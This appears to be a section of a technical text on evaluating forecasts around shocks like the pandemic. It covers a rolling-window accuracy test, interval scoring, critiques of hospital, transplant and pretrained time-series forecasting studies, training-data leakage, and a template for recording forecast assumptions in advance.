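Economists usually compare two forecasting methods with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in their losses (typically squared or absolute errors) by its standard error. The average can hide a large change in the methods' relative accuracy. If an adjustment raises the loss by 0.3 a month in 60 calm months and lowers it by 1.5 a month in the 12 months after a shock, the average difference is zero, and so is the test statistic.

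The econometricians Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published a test for such cases in 2010. It computes a similar statistic for a window that moves through the sample:

F(t) = (sum of the loss differences in the window) / (σ × √m)

Here m is the number of months in the window and σ measures the variability of the differences over the whole sample. If the monthly noise in the example has a standard deviation of 1, σ is about 1.2. With a 12-month window, F is around 0.9 in calm times, favouring the unadjusted method, and around 4.3 after the shock, favouring the adjustment.

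The critical value here is a little over 3, compared with 1.96 for a single test at the 5 per cent level. It is higher because the largest test statistic from many windows will often be large by chance. The post-shock gain in the example is significant by this standard, but the calm-period loss is too small to detect in any one window.

The result still depends on the length of the window. A 36-month window would mix the shock year with two calm ones, and a three-month window would let one or two extreme months determine the result. The test shows that relative performance changed, but a single change provides no evidence about how often such changes happen.

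### Scoring the intervals

A method can have good central forecasts and poor intervals, so the intervals need their own score. Coverage alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve full coverage with absurdly wide intervals. The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery recommended an interval score that penalises both width and misses:

score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

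The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. For a 95 per cent interval α is 0.05, so each unit of distance adds 40 to the score. Lower scores are better. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which a series has just crashed from 100 to 70.

| Treatment of the crash | 95% interval | Score if the outcome is 70 | 76 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it in full | 69 to 83 | 14 | 14 | 694 |
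| Delete it from the estimation only | 71 to 81 | 50 | 10 | 770 |
| Mark it as missing | 94 to 106 | 972 | 732 | 12 |
| Scale the volatility | 28 to 124 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The very wide interval is never the best of the four, but it has by far the lowest average score if the three outcomes are equally likely. If 76 and 100 were the only possible outcomes, deleting the crash would have a better expected score than the very wide interval only when the chance of 100 was below about 11 per cent.

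### Emergency visits in Palma

Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, tested how well models trained on data from before the pandemic worked after it. They trained the models on visits to one hospital from December 2015 to February 2018 and tuned them on the following year. They then tested the models on the year to February 2020 and, without retraining, on 2022. They did not use data from March 2020 to December 2021.

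Their preferred model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses the calendar and the numbers of residents and tourists, but no recent visit figures.

| Shift | SMAPE before the pandemic | SMAPE in 2022 | Typical error before (patients) | Typical error in 2022 (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 9.0% | 14.9% | 18.3 | 32.6 |
| Afternoon | 10.3% | 15.8% | 15.0 | 24.2 |
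| Night | 12.1% | 15.3% | 11.1 | 13.6 |

(The typical error is the root mean squared error.)

Crisafulli and colleagues conclude that hospitals should retrain such models as soon as they have enough new data. The errors grew, but the pandemic may not explain all of the increase. The training data were one to two years old in the first test and almost four to five years old in the second. Visits had been rising steadily, and a random forest cannot predict values above the range in its training data. A fair comparison would need an equally long gap without a pandemic, but the record starts in late 2015, too late to include one.

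The tourist figures may also have caused errors. The model estimates the number of tourists on a given day from the following month's figure a year earlier. If Crisafulli and colleagues kept this rule for 2022, that figure came from 2021, when travel was still depressed. The tourist figures were probably not the main problem, though, because versions without them did about as badly.

The 2022 test has no simple benchmark, because the time-series model used for comparison needs the previous year's visits, and that year was part of the excluded period. The test also did not include an adjusted version of the forecasts. Correcting the level of the forecasts with the first eight weeks of 2022 and scoring both versions on the rest of the year would have shown whether hospitals had to wait for enough data to retrain.

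### Organ transplants in two countries

In an expanding-window test, the forecaster re-estimates the model as new data arrive, as they would in practice. Filosi, Ceccarelli and colleagues did this for weekly organ transplants in the United States and Italy from 2014 to 2024 in *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks* (2026). For each test week, they fitted the model to all the data up to 4, 8 or 12 weeks earlier. They modelled the pandemic as a level shift, using an indicator that switches on in January 2020 and stays on.

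| Transplants | Average per week, 2014–2024 | Typical error, 4 weeks ahead | Typical error, 12 weeks ahead | Coverage of 95% intervals, 4 and 12 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, deceased donors | 613 | 66.9 | 49.8 | 75%, 92% |
| US, living donors | 124 | 16.7 | 20.9 | 100%, 100% |
| Italy, deceased donors | 67 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 100%, 100% |
| Italy, living donors | 6.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 100%, 92% |

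The forecasts for deceased donors in the United States seem to become more accurate further ahead, which usually means that there were too few test weeks. The tests do appear to have been short, because every coverage figure below 100 per cent equals 3/4, 7/8 or 11/12 after rounding, as it would with one miss in 4, 8 or 12 weeks. Even 12 weeks are too few to establish whether an interval is reliable. An interval with a true coverage of only 80 per cent would have more than a one-in-four chance of missing at most once in 12 weeks.

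If the test weeks come at the end of the data, they fall more than four years after the crash of spring 2020. They can then show whether the model works in calm conditions with the pandemic in its history, but not how it would have done during the recovery. The forecast results cover only the selected models. They don't include a no-change benchmark or a version without the pandemic indicator, so they can't show whether the indicator helped.

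A single indicator for almost five years can mislead because it averages the collapse and the recovery, and the forecasts are then based on that average. For deceased donors in Italy, the indicator lowers the level by 14 per cent from 2020 onwards, although Filosi and colleagues describe a rapid return towards the old path.

### Models that may have seen 2020

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues tested models pretrained on large collections of series from many fields, which can forecast a new series without further training. During the pandemic, the larger version of Salesforce's Moirai model missed New Zealand's annual growth by 2.54 points on average. The no-change forecast missed by 6.42 points, and TimeGPT, another pretrained model, missed by 5.57.

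Even if a test hides New Zealand's later figures from such a model, the model may have trained on data that a forecaster in early 2020 did not have. Its training data may include the same GDP series, or other countries' output, travel and electricity use in 2020, from which it may have learned that a collapse of this kind comes with a rapid rebound. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on series from their test. Moirai's large advantage is suspicious because past growth rates could not have predicted a lockdown. However, the base effects a year later were predictable, so part of the advantage may be genuine. With only 12 quarters, the difference between Moirai and the no-change forecast is not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

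Several studies from 2026 try to measure or remove this problem, which researchers call leakage. Yang and colleagues found 299 stretches of rainfall data in the training files of Chronos, Amazon's pretrained model, and compared them with records from nearby gauges that were not in the files. Training on a gauge's own record improved the model's score by less than 5.2 per cent, or 5.7 per cent on a more cautious calculation. But both groups of gauges had recorded much of the same weather, so the comparison cannot measure the benefit of training on data that cover a shared event, which is the main concern with 2020. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on that kind of leakage, in which training a small model on related series from the same dates changed its errors by about 12 per cent.

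Training a model on data from after the forecast date does not always improve its forecasts. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used financial models with a separate version for each year of training data. For US share returns, versions trained past the forecast date had larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons. Results were more mixed when the models were trained on shares from around the world. Returns are very hard to predict and their patterns change, so later data may be less relevant. A worldwide collapse and rebound is much more distinctive, so these results are probably a poor guide to it.

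Models can also be tested only on data from after their training ended. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) splits its test period at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of two language models. Their errors were about 13 per cent higher after that date. The errors of two time-series models whose training data contained none of the test series changed by less than 2 per cent, so the later period was probably no harder to forecast. Testing on recent data does not remove every advantage from training. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that pretrained models gained most on new Wikipedia page views, and that the model trained on older page views gained the most. That advantage helps in forecasting page views, but it may not carry over to an unfamiliar series.

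MACROCAST comes closest to a test on past data without hindsight. Carriero and colleagues first trained this small model on about ten million artificial series. For each forecast date, they then trained it further on data simulated from economic models, which they had estimated using only the figures available at that date. One month ahead, its typical error was 2.9 per cent below that of a simple autoregression, compared with 2.3 per cent for Chronos-2, a model without this safeguard against hindsight. But the artificial series include sudden steps and spikes, and the researchers chose them years after 2020, so the choice may reflect knowledge of the pandemic. The published scores also leave out the first half of 2020, so they do not show how well a pretrained model would have forecast at the onset of the pandemic.

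### What to record before the outcomes arrive

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems in the next shock by writing down their assumptions at the start. For example, an air route might normally carry 100,000 passengers a month but carry 40,000 during the shock.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Monthly passengers, as first published |
| Reference value | No-shock baseline of 100,000 a month, adjusted for the season |
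| Start of recovery | This month, at 40% of the baseline |
| End level | 90% of the baseline |
| Speed | Half-life of six months |
| Recovery ratio | 65% after six months, 77.5% after twelve |
| 80% interval after twelve months | 62% to 90% |
| Forecasts for comparison | No change (40%), and full recovery at the same speed (85% after twelve months) |
| Scheduled revisions | Every three months, by a pooling formula written down now |
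| Immediate revision | If a government closes the border or announces a reopening date |
| Scoring | Average error in passengers, and the interval score |

The forecaster should date the record and give a copy to someone else. If the route carries 70,000 passengers in month twelve, the forecast misses by 7,500, the no-change forecast by 30,000 and the full-recovery forecast by 15,000. The comparison with full recovery shows the value of assuming a lower end level, because the two forecasts are otherwise the same.

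The forecaster should record each revision as a new dated entry and score the original forecast as well as the revised ones. Comparing the scores shows how good the first assumptions were and whether the revision rule improved on them. Airlines also face strikes, storms and airspace closures. Keeping the same record for each of these would provide more independent trials than recording another hundred routes in one pandemic.
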